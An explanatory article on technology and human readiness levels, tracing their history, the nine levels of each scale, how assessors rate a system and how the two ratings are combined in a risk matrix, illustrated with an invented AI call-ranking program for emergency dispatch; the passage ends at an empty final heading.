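# Technology and human readiness levels for AI tools in emergency work

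## What technology readiness levels measure and what they leave out

A technology readiness level (TRL) is a rating from 1 to 9 of how mature a technology is. Level 1 means that researchers have observed the basic principles behind it, and level 9 means that the finished system has worked successfully in real operations. The US space agency NASA devised the scale. Defence and energy departments, and much of industry, now use it to decide what to fund, what to buy and what to send back for more work. A TRL doesn't measure how well people can work with the technology. A second scale, the human readiness levels (HRLs), measures this, and it became a US national standard in 2021.

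Both scales matter to emergency services adopting AI tools, such as programs that rank incoming calls or identify damaged buildings in aerial photographs. A program may do well in every technical test and still be useless during a flood because nobody has decided who reads its output or what they should do with it.

### From the Apollo years to the Pentagon

*Understanding Human Readiness Levels*, by Salazar, See and colleagues, traces the idea of technology readiness levels to 1969, at the peak of the Apollo programme. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified* credits the first scale, which had seven levels, to the researcher Stan Sadin in 1974. Sadin, Povinelli and Rosen (1989) first formally defined the levels in *The NASA technology push towards future space mission systems*, a paper on how NASA should organise its technology programme. The levels helped NASA judge how far a technology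 has to develop before someone else can usefully take it over. According to the National Academies' *NASA Technology Readiness Levels*, a 1995 white paper extended the scale to nine levels.

The scale spread to weapons buying through the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. In 1999 GAO reported that programmes that built immature technology into their products ran a higher risk of delays and cost overruns, and it recommended wider use of TRLs. The US Department of Defense formally endorsed them in 2001, according to its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023).

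### The nine levels

In plain words, and following the Pentagon's version, the levels are these:

| TRL | What someone has shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed and reported the basic principles. |
| 2 | Someone has worked out a concept or a possible application. |
| 3 | Analysis and experiments show that the critical function can work (a proof of concept). |
| 4 | The main components work in a laboratory, in rough form. |
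| 5 | The components work in a relevant environment, meaning one that resembles the conditions of use. |
| 6 | A model or prototype of the system works in a relevant environment. |
| 7 | A prototype works in an operational environment, under the conditions of actual use. |
| 8 | The completed system has passed its tests and demonstrations. |
| 9 | The completed system has proved itself in successful missions. |

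Agencies define the levels slightly differently, so a number alone can mislead. The short list in the National Academies' *Table of Technology Readiness Levels* describes level 5 as validation at laboratory scale, while the Pentagon's definition calls for validation in a relevant environment.

A level applies to a particular design. NASA's example is the fuel cell, which combines hydrogen and oxygen to make electricity. The space shuttle's fuel cells were at TRL 9. A proposed major improvement to them would start at TRL 1, while the old design would stay at 9. Moving from TRL 1 to TRL 9 usually takes years. The NASA manager Fay Collier called it "almost meteoric" when chevrons, the saw-toothed edges that make some jet engines quieter, went from basic concept to commercial aircraft in about seven years.

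### How assessors arrive at a number

Assessors rate the critical technologies in a system one by one. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) defines a critical technology as one that is new or used in a new way, and that the system needs to meet its requirements on time and within budget. A new image classifier that sends its results to a radio operator would probably qualify, but a radio that crews have carried for ten years normally would not.

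The team then collects test results for each critical technology and compares them with the definitions. At each higher level, the tested item must be closer to its final form, more fully integrated with the rest of the system, and tested in a more realistic setting. The team writes a report, and if a technology falls short, the programme draws up a plan for maturing it.

Suppose a company builds a program that transcribes emergency calls during a flood and ranks them by urgency. The program is at about TRL 4 once the transcriber and the ranking model run together on recorded calls in the developer's office. A fuller prototype that can handle a replay of a whole night's calls, including bad lines and shouting, would reach TRL 5 or 6. TRL 7 requires a trial in a working dispatch centre, and TRL 9 requires a record of use in real floods.

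Some agencies assess a technology's level with a questionnaire, known as a TRL calculator. The US Energy Department's calculator has 125 questions across the nine levels. Nine of them are at level 1, including whether anyone has developed a fundamental concept or scientific principle for the technology. The Air Force Research Laboratory has a similar tool. Frameworks of this kind also set exit criteria, which are the conditions a technology must meet, with supporting evidence, before it moves up a level.

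Assigning a TRL still involves subjective judgement. GAO notes that scientists, programme managers and systems engineers view readiness from different perspectives, so their results vary, and that managers often assume a technology will mature faster than it does. The Pentagon's guidebook lists organisational culture and bias among the method's limits. An assessment also holds only for the date the team made it.

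### What the rating is for

Technology readiness levels serve first as a shared vocabulary. A laboratory, a contractor and a budget office can all say "level 4" and mean roughly the same thing. Salazar and colleagues count this among the scale's main advantages, along with pushing developers to test. Managers also use the scale to estimate how much work remains and to keep unproven parts out of larger systems.

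In American defence purchasing, the idea has legal force. A major weapons programme cannot pass Milestone B, the decision that opens full engineering development, until the responsible official certifies that its technology has worked in a relevant environment. The check is meant to catch programmes like the Army's Future Combat Systems, a family of new weapons and information systems. Nextgov's *GAO Guide Helps Agencies Tell When Emerging Tech is Primetime Ready* (2016) recounts that GAO found 42 of the programme's 44 critical elements still immature in 2008, halfway through its timeline, and that the Army later scrapped it after five years and $12 billion.

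GAO acknowledged in 2020 that some agencies had played down readiness assessments or questioned their value, and that the federal government had no generally accepted way of evaluating technology other than the TRL scale.

### A missile that soldiers could not fire well

The Stinger is an anti-aircraft missile that a soldier fires from the shoulder. *The Human Touch*, an article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, reports that the Army designed it to hit incoming aircraft 60% of the time, but that the original design would have hit only 30% of the time when soldiers used it. Firing it took 18 steps. The Army also found that the designers had not fully analysed the gunner's tasks, had set no requirement for portability and had given too little thought to users' physical and mental abilities.

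The article cites no test report for the two percentages, but Army research from the 1980s points the same way and explains the mechanism. Nelson, Schmitz and Promisel (1984), in *The Impact of Personnel Quality on STINGER Weapon System Performance*, treated the performance of the whole system as a product:

total effectiveness = operator performance × equipment performance

Operator performance here is the share of targets for which the gunner carries out every task in the firing sequence correctly. If the equipment works 60% of the time and the Army wants a total success rate of 50%, the gunner must get the whole sequence right at least 83% of the time (0.50 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.83). If the 60% in the APL article describes how the missile performs when the gunner makes no errors, the same calculation puts real gunners at 0.50, which means that half of all engagements would have failed through gunner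 error even if the equipment had always worked.

Nelson and colleagues took their data from two field tests, one on flat American terrain in good visibility and one in the mountains of West Germany in poor visibility. The gunners met the required standard in about half of the scenarios. Soldiers who scored in the lower half of the military's aptitude test made up 78% of the Army's Stinger gunners, and the study projected that they would miss the standard in every scenario. That projection is uncertain because the researchers had no aptitude scores for the test gunners and assumed that they came from the upper half. They estimated how lower-scoring gunners would perform from results with the Redeye, an older missile with similar firing steps. They proposed either a simpler weapon or better-trained and more carefully selected gunners.

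*Reverse Engineering* (Promisel, Hartel and colleagues, 1985), a broader Army inquiry into the origin of such problems, traced the development of four systems, including the Stinger, and found that requirements, tests and management decisions all centred on hardware. For example, the scoring rules for the Black Hawk helicopter's reliability tests let assessors leave out failures that soldiers had caused. With those failures left out, the helicopter flew 3.32 hours between failures. When human errors were counted, the figure fell to 2.32 hours, and the average time between aborted missions fell from about 30 hours to about 18.

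The Army authorised production of the Stinger in 1978, and the Pentagon endorsed the TRL scale only in 2001, so a TRL could not have helped the missile's buyers. The case is still relevant because the scale's definitions share the same focus on equipment. Levels 7 to 9 involve operational settings and real missions, which often expose clumsy controls. But the definitions do not specify who has to operate the system, so a demonstration by the developer's own experts can satisfy them. By level 7 the design is also nearly fixed, which is late to discover a problem. The Pentagon's 2023 guidebook includes a section on human considerations, but the nine levels have no place to record the findings.

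### Words for the human side

Human systems integration is the engineering practice of designing staffing, training, interfaces, safety and working conditions together with the technology. Larkin, Charm and colleagues (2015) explain it with a rifle in *Keeping design on target*. The traditional accuracy test clamps the rifle in a stand and measures how tightly its shots group at 300 metres. Their fuller measure also includes whether left-handed soldiers and soldiers with small hands can reach the fire selector, and how well the design helps a shooter steady their aim and recover from recoil. For the invented call-ranking program, human systems integration would mean planning the night shift, the training and the screen layout while developers are still writing the software.

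A human-AI team consists of people and an AI system that share a task, each with assigned parts of it. In the invented dispatch centre, the program transcribes and ranks the calls, a dispatcher decides which crew goes where, and a supervisor watches the whole queue. Deciding who does which part is called function allocation. The centre might let the program reorder the queue but never close a call. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's HRL standard, *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021), notes that this division of work can be fixed or change over time. A supervisor might give the program more of the sorting when many calls come in and take it back when the rush ends.

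Misuse is using a tool in an unintended way that harms the job or people. A fire captain who takes a low urgency ranking as proof that a building is safe to enter is misusing the program, which never assessed the building. Disuse is neglecting a tool that would help. After two false alarms, dispatchers might close the ranking window and go back to answering calls in order of arrival, leaving a trapped family to wait even though the program had ranked their call first. Promisel and colleagues found that the Army's test set for diagnosing faults in the M1 tank was so unwieldy and hard to connect that it discouraged mechanics from using it.

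### Why emergencies make the omission costly

Engineers use the term "operational use conditions" for the circumstances in which people will work with a system, such as how many users there are, how fast the work moves, and how tired or stressed they are. Emergencies make most of these conditions extreme. People may have to decide on an evacuation or rescue within minutes, and a wrong decision can lead to deaths. Their information is partial and often contradictory, because people in the worst-hit streets may be unable to call. Power and mobile networks fail, so a tool that depends on a distant server may stop working when its users need it most. Volunteers, neighbouring fire services and officials on loan work side by side, though they may never have met, and some use software they first saw that morning.

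Ordinary testing can miss all of this, even in a well-drilled army. The Stinger's operating concept called for teams of two, so nobody assessed how well a gunner would do alone, although that situation could be common. A county that tests its call-ranking program with a full, rested and trained shift runs the same risk.

For decades buyers had no standard measure of human readiness. When the Pentagon adopted the HRL standard in 2025, its director of specialty engineering, Chris DeLuca, called this lack "a critical gap", according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025). A TRL of 9 for the call-ranking program would mean that the software works. The county would still need to know whether the intended users can do the job with it in this setting, which the human readiness levels address.

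## The nine human readiness levels and how a rating is reached

A human readiness level (HRL) is a rating from 1 to 9 of how ready a technology is for its intended users in its intended setting. The published scope statement from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) treats human readiness as a property of the technology, and the HFES draft of January 2021 explicitly excludes operators' current physical or mental state. A county's call-ranking program therefore keeps the same HRL even if half of the county's dispatchers are off sick.

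Judi See, a systems engineer at the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, chaired the committee that wrote the standard. *Maturation of the Human Readiness Level Scale* (See, 2020) traces how the scale developed from 2010 to 2020.

### From a conference panel to a national standard

In May 2010 Hector Acosta proposed human readiness levels during a panel at the Aerospace Medical Association's annual meeting in Phoenix, so that reviews of a technology's maturity would also cover the human side. The same year Eric Phillips, whose master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School Acosta supervised, wrote the first nine-level version. Fifteen specialists in human systems integration and defence purchasing thought the scale would help with planning and managing risk, and they asked for fuller descriptions of each level. A practitioner then tried the scale on an Air Force programme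 in development and recommended a longer list of activities.

Mica Endsley, the Air Force's chief scientist from 2013 to 2015, argued that the Pentagon should require HRLs alongside TRLs. A Defense Department working group began refining the scale in 2014, with more than 20 members from the armed services and civilian agencies such as NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration. Salazar and colleagues say the group wanted a progress meter to show programme managers how far the human factors work had come.

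In 2014 Michael O'Neil, also at the Naval Postgraduate School, designed an alternative framework for the Coast Guard that scored each area of human systems integration from 1 to 5 for its effect on the whole system. Handley, See and Savage-Knepshield, in *Human Readiness Levels and Human Views as Tools for User-Centered Design*, recount that researchers compared the HRL scale with nine other management tools and concluded that its distinctive use was to inform executives. A single number suits that purpose, and the scale's developers copied the TRL format because managers already knew it.

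According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Setting standards*, See first heard the phrase "human readiness levels" at a talk in 2015, then studied whether the idea would be useful at Sandia. In August 2019 Sandia, Old Dominion University and the Naval Postgraduate School set up a second working group, which had 38 specialists from 25 organisations by late 2020. The group finished defining the levels and tried the scale on past cases. According to HFES, the writing committee started work in September 2020, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approved the standard a year later. HFES must review or reaffirm it every five years, so the first review is due in 2026.

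The titles of levels 6 and 7 referred to "human-system interfaces" in the 2020 working version and refer to "human systems design" in the published standard. A reader could take the earlier phrase to mean screens and controls. The draft defines the later one to include procedures, the order of tasks, training and the surrounding organisation, so a dispatch centre with a clear screen but no agreed procedure for acting on what it shows would fall short.

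### The scale at a glance

The definitions below put the published wording into plain language. Handley and colleagues reproduce that wording, as do Steelman and Handley, in *A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)*. The settings and test participants come from the HFES draft.

| HRL | What someone has done | Setting and people in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed and reported basic principles of human characteristics, performance and behaviour. | Laboratory and paper studies, with whoever is available |
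| 2 | Specialists have defined human-centred concepts, applications and design guidelines. | Applied research and study of existing systems, with whoever is available |
| 3 | Specialists have set the requirements that will support people's performance with the technology. | Laboratory studies and field observation with a rough proof of concept |
| 4 | The team has modelled the design, tested parts of tasks and compared the options. | Laboratory or controlled field setting, with mock-ups |
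| 5 | The team has evaluated prototypes in simulations of parts of real missions. | People independent of the design team who resemble the intended users |
| 6 | The design for human use is mature, and the team has demonstrated it in a realistic simulation or the actual setting. | A working prototype and fully representative users |
| 7 | The team has tested and verified the design in an operational environment. | The final development version and representative users |
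| 8 | The team has tested and verified the design in mission operations and won approval for it. | The production version and representative users |
| 9 | People use the system successfully across its operational envelope while specialists monitor how they get on. | Real operations and the intended users |

Representative users are test participants who share the relevant characteristics of the people who will use the system, but they need not be the same people. The operational envelope is the set of tasks and conditions in which people can use the system safely.

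The draft follows a helmet-mounted display through all nine levels. The device projects text and symbols onto a pilot's transparent visor. The aircraft is already a mature product, and only the display starts at level 1. The example is an illustration that lists the work at each level but gives no test results. *Human Readiness Levels Explained* (See, 2021) also uses a helmet-mounted display.

### Levels 1 to 3: finding out what people need

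At level 1, researchers study people before there is a product. They look at how well people see, think, move and work together in the conditions the new idea would involve, and sketch how someone might use it. For the helmet display, they study how wide and bright the image must be, how vibration and lag affect the pilot, and whether the display causes illusions or disorientation. They also study whether its weight could injure the pilot's neck in a hard turn or an ejection. To leave the level, the team has to identify and describe, in basic terms, how people will be involved. The draft lists only four questions for this level.

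User roles first appear at level 2, where specialists briefly describe the main tasks for each role. In the helmet example, the roles are pilot and maintainer. These descriptions are partly guesswork, but later decisions about who does what build on them. The team also studies people who use similar equipment, looks for likely errors and misuse, and chooses measures of good performance. In the example, specialists interview operators of the head-up displays that the helmet would replace. They write guidelines for weight, mounting and optics, and for fitting heads from the 5th to the 95th percentile in size. The technology can move to the next level once the main principles for design and training are in place.

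Level 3 has 15 questions in the draft, more than any other level. By this point the programme must have hired and funded human systems specialists. They work out what each role has to know and decide, which tasks the machine could take over, and what information people and machines need to share. They also estimate how many people the system will need and what skills and training they must have. The results become requirements with testable measures. For the helmet these include limits on the load on the neck, a manageable workload for the pilot and maximum times for maintenance jobs. The specialists define the target population as 95% of male and female military personnel.

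To leave level 3, the team must complete the analyses and write the human requirements into the specification for the whole system. A major gap in knowledge about how the technology affects people can hold the project back if nobody has a plan to close it.

Mistakes at this stage are hard to catch later, because the later tests measure performance against these requirements. The Stinger's designers had no requirement for portability, so a test against their requirements could not have failed the missile for being hard to carry. Similarly, if nobody writes down that one dispatcher must be able to run the call-ranking program alone, the program can pass every later test even if it takes two dispatchers to run.

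### Levels 4 to 6: prototypes and simulators

At level 4, designers use models and mock-ups, which may be as crude as a static picture of a screen, to compare options while changes are easy to make. In the helmet example, they use a computer model of the human body to check fit and muscle fatigue, and another program to predict the pilot's workload. They project sample text through prototype optics to see whether people can read it against realistic backgrounds. They also decide how much to automate and how the pilot can override the automation.

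Specialists must now propose ways to handle safety, staffing, training and environmental problems, because fewer options would remain later. The exit criteria are updated task analyses, an updated division of work between people and machine, and test results that qualified specialists judge satisfactory. Every level from 4 to 8 requires that judgement for exit.

Up to level 4, teams may test with convenience samples (whoever is at hand, such as students, colleagues or retired operators). At level 5, the draft requires participants who are independent of the design team and more like the intended users, though they need not match them fully. After an ANSI audit, HFES (2023) proposed firmer text that would rule out convenience samples from level 5 onwards and encourage teams to involve representative users earlier whenever they can.

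This greatly changes what a test can show. Someone who helped build a program knows where the buttons are and what the odd abbreviations mean, so their success with it is weak evidence that a newcomer will succeed.

At level 5, pilots fly parts of missions in simulators with a better prototype of the helmet display. The team measures their speed, errors, workload and situation awareness (how well they grasp what is happening around them). Engineers also run crash tests on sleds with dummies. The display can move past level 5 when specialists are satisfied with how people performed in these more realistic tests.

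At level 6 the tests must cover the full range of tasks, including emergencies and other abnormal events. Earlier tests may include some unusual conditions, but a team could reach level 5 after simulating only parts of the job. The tests also include training and maintenance tasks. The participants now fully represent the intended users, and the emphasis shifts from their opinions to objective measures such as errors and response times. In the helmet example, pilots fly a range of missions in a full-motion cockpit simulator.

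The team also has to build a system for reporting and fixing problems people have using the tool after release. The team can test it by causing errors on purpose and checking whether the system records them and finds the root cause. A report that stops at "operator error" would fail this test if the real cause were a badly designed control.

The published title of level 6 states that the team has demonstrated the design in a realistic simulation or the actual setting. The draft title left this out, although the draft's exit criteria for the level already required it.

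Level 6 is also the last level at which designers can remove a problem cheaply. According to the draft, changing a system after its design is final can cost up to 60 to 100 times as much as changing it earlier. That figure comes from engineering texts of the 1990s, so it is a rough guide at best for software that developers can update overnight.

### Levels 7 to 9: real equipment and real use

A technology needs operational hardware and software to reach level 7, because simulations are no longer enough. Representative users carry out the full range of tasks with the final development version in an operational environment. The engineering design is essentially frozen, so the specialists now mainly check that earlier improvements work rather than suggest new ones. In the helmet example, pilots use the display in an aircraft cockpit, with real vibration and changing light.

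The draft's second example, a computer system that replaces manual call handling and ambulance dispatch, is closer to emergency work. At level 7, testers try the system with moving vehicles, areas without radio coverage, failed satellite positioning and wrong vehicle locations. Each of these can lead to bad decisions even when the program is correct, because the dispatcher has to notice that the map is wrong and know what to do next.

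Before a technology can leave level 7, specialists must be satisfied with people's performance across all these tasks. But it can move up with a critical guideline still unmet if the specialists and designers agree on a plan to deal with it. The same applies at level 6. A technology rated 7 or 8 may therefore still have unmet critical guidelines, and a buyer would benefit from asking which ones.

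At level 8 people use the production version in mission operations. Specialists compare the planned tasks with what people actually do, which can reveal steps users skip or shortcuts they invent. This is the last chance to fix problems before release. Representative pilots have to find the helmet's final version, manuals and training acceptable.

The draft title for level 8 also refers to testing and validating "total human-system performance", while the published title refers to testing and verifying the "human systems design". Engineers generally use "verify" for checking a product against its requirements and "validate" for checking that it does the job people need. By that usage the published title is narrower, though Handley and colleagues still describe the level as a check of human performance with the production system.

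Level 9 means the intended users are working successfully with the system in real operations. Specialists keep collecting data on errors, accidents, workarounds and training for as long as the system is in use, and recommend changes. The draft warns that the office that developed a system may close soon after release, so a separate team may have to take over the monitoring. In the helmet example, the team monitors near-miss reports and interviews pilots. An emergency service that installs a tool and never reviews it is not doing the work of level 9, however long its staff have used the tool.

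An HRL, like a TRL, applies to a particular design, so an upgrade starts the process again. In the draft's example, the helmet display is at TRL 9 and HRL 9 some years later, when it gets better optics and more information on the visor. The specialists go back to level 1 and ask whether the extra information could overload the pilot. They reuse the earlier analyses and tests where they still apply, so the second pass through the levels is shorter.

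### Where training fits

Training is part of an HRL assessment. The draft groups it with staffing numbers and staff skills, because a change in one usually affects the others. At level 3 the specialists estimate what training users will need, and at level 4 they propose ways to provide it or reduce the need for it. At level 7 they test the training with representative users, and at level 8 they must show that it works. At level 9 they keep checking all of the training, from the first classroom session to refresher courses.

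The county has to check its own records to find out whether a particular dispatcher has taken the course, because the rating doesn't cover that. If untrained volunteers use a program rated HRL 8, the supervisor can learn little from the rating about how the night will go, because the people in the tests were trained.

Fatigue and stress are part of a system's operational use conditions, so testers should check that people can still use it when they are as tired and stressed as crews usually get. The scale does not measure how tired a particular shift is.

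Training is also a weak remedy for poor design. The draft gives priority to design changes that remove a problem altogether, at least while such changes are easy to make. In the Sandia article, See says that once the design is "set in stone, what you're left to do is train the user". A county that buys a finished product is usually in this position from the start, because it can write procedures and run courses but can seldom change the design.

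### How an assessor reaches a rating

The assessor must be a qualified human systems specialist, whom the draft describes as someone with training or experience in human factors or a related field, typically with an advanced degree or a certificate. In the procedure set out by Handley and colleagues, one or more specialists on the development team work through a series of questions, estimate the HRL, write down their reasons and report the result to the programme's managers. The specialists rate human readiness independently of technology readiness, and the managers receive both ratings at the same decision points. The standard also has a matrix for judging the risk when the two ratings differ.

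The questions follow the model of the TRL calculators. The 2020 version of the scale had 74 yes/no questions. One at level 1 asked whether anyone had identified the key characteristics of potential users. The January 2021 draft has 99, divided like this:

| HRL | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in the draft | 4 | 6 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 13 | 13 | 6 |

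Handley and colleagues count 39 questions in the first four levels, which matches the draft. Many questions recur at later levels with more realistic testing. At level 4, for example, specialists ask whether they have updated the division of work between people and machine based on modelling and part-task tests. At level 7, they ask whether they have evaluated that division with the final development version in an operational environment.

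A "yes" often requires acceptable results as well as completed work. At level 4, the assessor must say whether the team has collected data on human performance and whether the data meet the chosen measures. Suppose users of the call-ranking program fill in a standard workload questionnaire after a test. The assessor can answer "yes" only if a qualified specialist finds the scores acceptable. If the dispatchers report that the program overwhelms them, the technology stays at its current level.

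Each "yes" also needs written evidence. At level 5, this evidence includes the updated task descriptions, the reasons for the current division of work, the performance data, a test plan, a test report and a draft plan for the level 6 tests. Another specialist could use it to check the rating, which is hard when the only evidence is a supplier's assurance.

Some questions will not suit every system, so the draft lets qualified specialists choose which ones apply and which need a "yes" before the technology can move up. This is sensible, since a program used in an office does not need an ejection test. However, two programmes can both report HRL 6 after answering different questions, so a buyer comparing them would need to see both lists. A manager under pressure could also try to have an awkward question dropped. The main protections against this are the specialist's independent judgement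 and the written reasons. The 2019 working group ran a small test of whether different assessors reach the same answer.

For purchases that must reach users within two years, the draft suggests saving time by using existing research on human abilities to confirm that levels 1 and 2 are already complete. It adds that this route does not suit very new technologies for which nobody has yet worked out the human limits or design guidelines. The draft calls its advice on these purchasing routes preliminary, but the warning is relevant to any agency that wants a new kind of AI tool before the next storm season.

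Software built in small pieces may not have one clear rating, so the draft allows these projects a breakdown showing what share of the system is at each level. In its example, 30% of the dispatch system has reached level 6, 15% is still at level 2, and the rest is spread over the levels between. The breakdown is more informative than a single rating but loses the simplicity that attracted executives to the scale.

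### The missing process

An assessor can answer the questions only if someone has already done the interviews, task analyses and user tests. The standard does not explain how to organise this work. The draft states that it gives no detailed process for human systems assessments, and it refers readers to other standards and to organisations' own handbooks. The published version adds an appendix on "process considerations", but *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)* (Handley, 2025) finds that the standard identifies no process for generating the data behind a rating. The standard relies on each organisation's existing policies, and many organisations have no formal process for human systems integration.

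Holly Handley, a professor at Old Dominion University, helped lead the 2019 working group, so this criticism comes from one of the scale's developers. As a remedy, the paper matches the nine levels to the activities in an existing framework for human systems integration and gives examples of data that could meet the criteria at each level.

Handley and colleagues suggest another source of data for the early levels, a set of eight models called Human Views. Systems engineers use them to record the human side of a system, including its tasks, job roles, lines of communication and training needs. Of the 39 questions in levels 1 to 4, 35 match one of these models directly. After level 4, when the design has moved past the planning stage, the models stop being useful and the evidence has to come mainly from people using the technology.

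The standard is free to download, but a county emergency office would have to find a qualified assessor, take dispatchers off their shifts and arrange a realistic trial before it could answer most of the questions from level 5 upwards. Large defence programmes can call on specialists, simulators and test crews for this work. The office could instead ask the supplier for the evidence and check whether the people in the supplier's tests resembled its own staff.

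## Reading the two ratings together

The readiness gap, a technology's TRL minus its HRL, is often more informative than either number. A call-ranking program at TRL 7 and HRL 4 has a gap of 3, which means the engineering is three levels ahead of the work to make it ready for its users.

### How the levels line up

The human scale is designed so that each level matches the TRL with the same number. The January 2021 draft standard from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) gives timing as the reason. Engineers settle a system's hardware, software and functions step by step, and each choice limits what users will later be able to do with it. Human systems specialists can influence a choice only while it is still open, so they have to keep pace with the engineers. At level 4, for example, engineers test the main components together in a laboratory while specialists test mock-ups and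 parts of tasks in a similar setting.

Handley and colleagues note that a gap can open between the two ratings when someone applies an existing technology in a new setting. Suppose a rescue team adopts an insurer's program for spotting damaged roofs. The program has been tested for years, but rescuers have different tasks and far less time, so specialists must check which earlier findings about its users still hold. The TRL may also have to drop, because the earlier tests covered a different use. A supplier will exaggerate the gap by setting the old TRL beside a new HRL, or hide it by quoting the old values for both.

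### The risk matrix

The draft includes a grid with TRLs along one side and HRLs along the other. Each cell gives the risk to the programme as low, moderate, high or very high, or marks the pair as impossible. The draft also sets out the rules in words:

| Gap (TRL minus HRL) | Risk at TRL 1 to 5 | Risk at TRL 6 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low | Low |
| 1 | Moderate | High |
| 2 | High | Very high |
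| 3 or more | Very high | Very high |

The rules tighten at TRL 6 because at TRL 7 engineers have nearly frozen the design and the programme shifts from improving the technology to full-scale testing and production.

In three cells of the draft, the grid and the written rules give different risk ratings. For TRL 6 with HRL 5, the grid gives moderate risk and the written rule gives high. For TRL 6 with HRL 4, and for TRL 7 with HRL 5, the grid gives high and the rule gives very high. The written rule is stricter each time and includes a reason. An assessor should check these cells in the edition that HFES published rather than in a copy of the draft. If any doubt remains, the stricter rating is the safer choice. At worst, a manager pays for more user testing just before the design freezes, when the results can still change the design.

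### When the human work runs ahead

The gap can also be negative, with HRL ahead of TRL. Early in a project this is usually harmless and often useful, because specialists can study how people cope with information overload before anyone has a product in mind. Software teams can also test mock-ups with users and reach HRL 4 or 5 while the program is at TRL 2 or 3. The draft treats a lead of one or two levels as safe in the early stages, although its grid marks HRL 3 at TRL 1 as moderate risk. A lead of more than two levels is generally impossible.

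HRL 7 requires operational hardware and software, so no technology can reach it before TRL 7. From that level on, an HRL above the TRL suggests that someone has counted user tests on equipment that was not ready for them. In the grid, an HRL one level above the TRL is a moderate risk.

Boring (2022), in *Implications of Human Reliability Analysis for Human Readiness Levels*, uses nuclear reactors to show how either rating can be ahead of the other. If a company perfects the reactor before working out how people will run it, the regulator cannot license the design until operators have shown that they can control it. If a company demonstrates an impressive automated control room in which most of the automation is simulated, it has a prototype with no mature technology behind it.

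Researchers call such simulations "Wizard of Oz" demonstrations, and they are easy to stage with AI. A colleague in the next room could rank the emergency calls by hand while dispatchers try out the screen. The test would show whether dispatchers can read the display, but not how they react to the program's errors, because the colleague would make different mistakes. The team would have to test those reactions with the real model.

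### Three invented cases

The call-ranking program is at TRL 7 and HRL 4, a gap of 3, so its risk is very high under both the grid and the written rules. The supplier has run a prototype in a working dispatch centre, possibly with its own engineers operating it. Its tests of how people use the program have covered only mock-ups and parts of tasks, with whoever was available. It has not yet tested the program with people from outside the design team, rehearsed the full range of calls and breakdowns, or tried the final version with representative dispatchers. The county could postpone the purchase, pay for those tests or give the program a smaller job. The matrix doesn't show which option is best or how the tests would go. If dispatchers find the program easy to use, the gap could close with very little redesign.

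A different team has a mock-up at TRL 3 and HRL 4. The gap is −1 and the risk is low. The ranking model is only a proof of concept on a researcher's laptop, but specialists have shown dispatchers sample screens and learned that the dispatchers want to see a reason beside each ranking. The engineers can still design the model to supply one. If the dispatchers had first asked for this at TRL 7, the supplier might have had to rebuild the model or leave the reasons out.

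If the program has reached 8 on both scales, the gap is 0 and the risk is low. Representative dispatchers have used the production version in mission operations and specialists have approved the results, so the main task left is to monitor how people work with it.

"Low" here refers only to the risk from a mismatch. A program at TRL 2 and HRL 2 also has a gap of 0, but it is not ready for use in a flood. Handley and colleagues find equal ratings in early research encouraging, but say it is too soon to know whether they will stay equal. They say equal ratings just before production give a good chance that the system will be both mature and usable. When the HRL trails by five levels, they see a rising risk unless managers put money and staff into the human side. A manager therefore needs to see both ratings as well as the gap.

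### What the subtraction assumes

The levels are ordered categories, so the step from level 5 to level 6 need not be the same size as the step from 1 to 2. A technology at TRL 2 and HRL 1 has a gap of 1, and so does a technology at TRL 3 and HRL 2. To close the gap, specialists must answer the draft's 6 questions for HRL 2 in the first case and its 15 questions for HRL 3 in the second. The two scales also measure different things, so subtracting an HRL from a TRL does not give a distance on a common scale.

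For a single project, this objection is weaker than it seems. The matrix is a lookup table, so the authors could judge each pair of levels directly and assign it a risk, which requires only that the levels be distinct and in order. The rules become stricter from TRL 6 up, which shows that the authors didn't think a gap of 1 always means the same thing.

Doing further arithmetic with the gaps is harder to defend. Suppose a state agency tracks four AI projects with gaps of 0, 0, 0 and 4. The average is 1, the same as for four projects that are each one level behind. One project in the first group is in serious trouble and the other three need nothing, but the average doesn't show this.

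### One number for a system with many parts

The same problem arises inside a single system. Suppose the call-ranking program has ten parts that people work with and is at TRL 7 as a whole. Nine parts, including the transcript window and the map, are at HRL 7. The tenth, the procedure for overruling a ranking, is at HRL 3 because nobody has done more than write down its requirements. The average HRL is 6.6, which rounds to 7 and gives a gap of 0 and low risk, while using the lowest HRL gives a gap of 4 and very high risk.

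For this program, the lowest-rated part is clearly the better guide, since a dispatcher who cannot overrule a bad ranking may send a crew to the wrong street. The software firm ArgonDigital describes the same rule for technology readiness, where a system's TRL is the lowest TRL among its parts. The rule also works when the steps between levels are unequal, because finding the lowest level requires only that the levels be in order.

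Rating a system by its lowest-rated part has two drawbacks, though. A minor part, such as a seldom-used report screen, can hold down the rating of the whole system, and managers see no change in the rating while a team improves the other parts. GAO addresses the first drawback by rating only critical technologies, and an assessor could do the same for human readiness by deciding in advance which tasks are critical.

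When every part of a system has to work, even the lowest rating among the parts can be too optimistic for the whole. With the Stinger, gunners' errors and equipment failures compounded, so the whole did worse than either part. Several middling parts can make a poor system in the same way, although readiness levels are not probabilities and should not be multiplied.

Some engineers have tried to combine ratings more formally. Slides from the Air Force's graduate school, AFIT, show a composite System Readiness Level that runs from 0 to 1. A score of 0.60 to 0.79 places a system in development and demonstration, 0.80 to 0.89 in production, and 0.90 or more in operation and support. Two decimal places suggest more precision than the underlying categories have, and a manager can't tell from a score of 0.82 which part is weak.

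Another option is to use one scale from the start. When researchers at Sandia National Laboratories asked 24 designers and managers to rank four ways of accounting for human readiness, no option ranked first on every measure. The most frequent first choice was a TRL scale with human criteria built in. This scale would reduce paperwork and leave no separate human rating for a manager to ignore. But the call-ranking program at TRL 7 and HRL 4 would presumably get a single 4, and its manager would no longer see that the engineering was nearly done and the user testing was not. Keeping two ratings and naming the weakest part beside each would preserve that information and add only one line to the report.

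### What the cut-offs rest on

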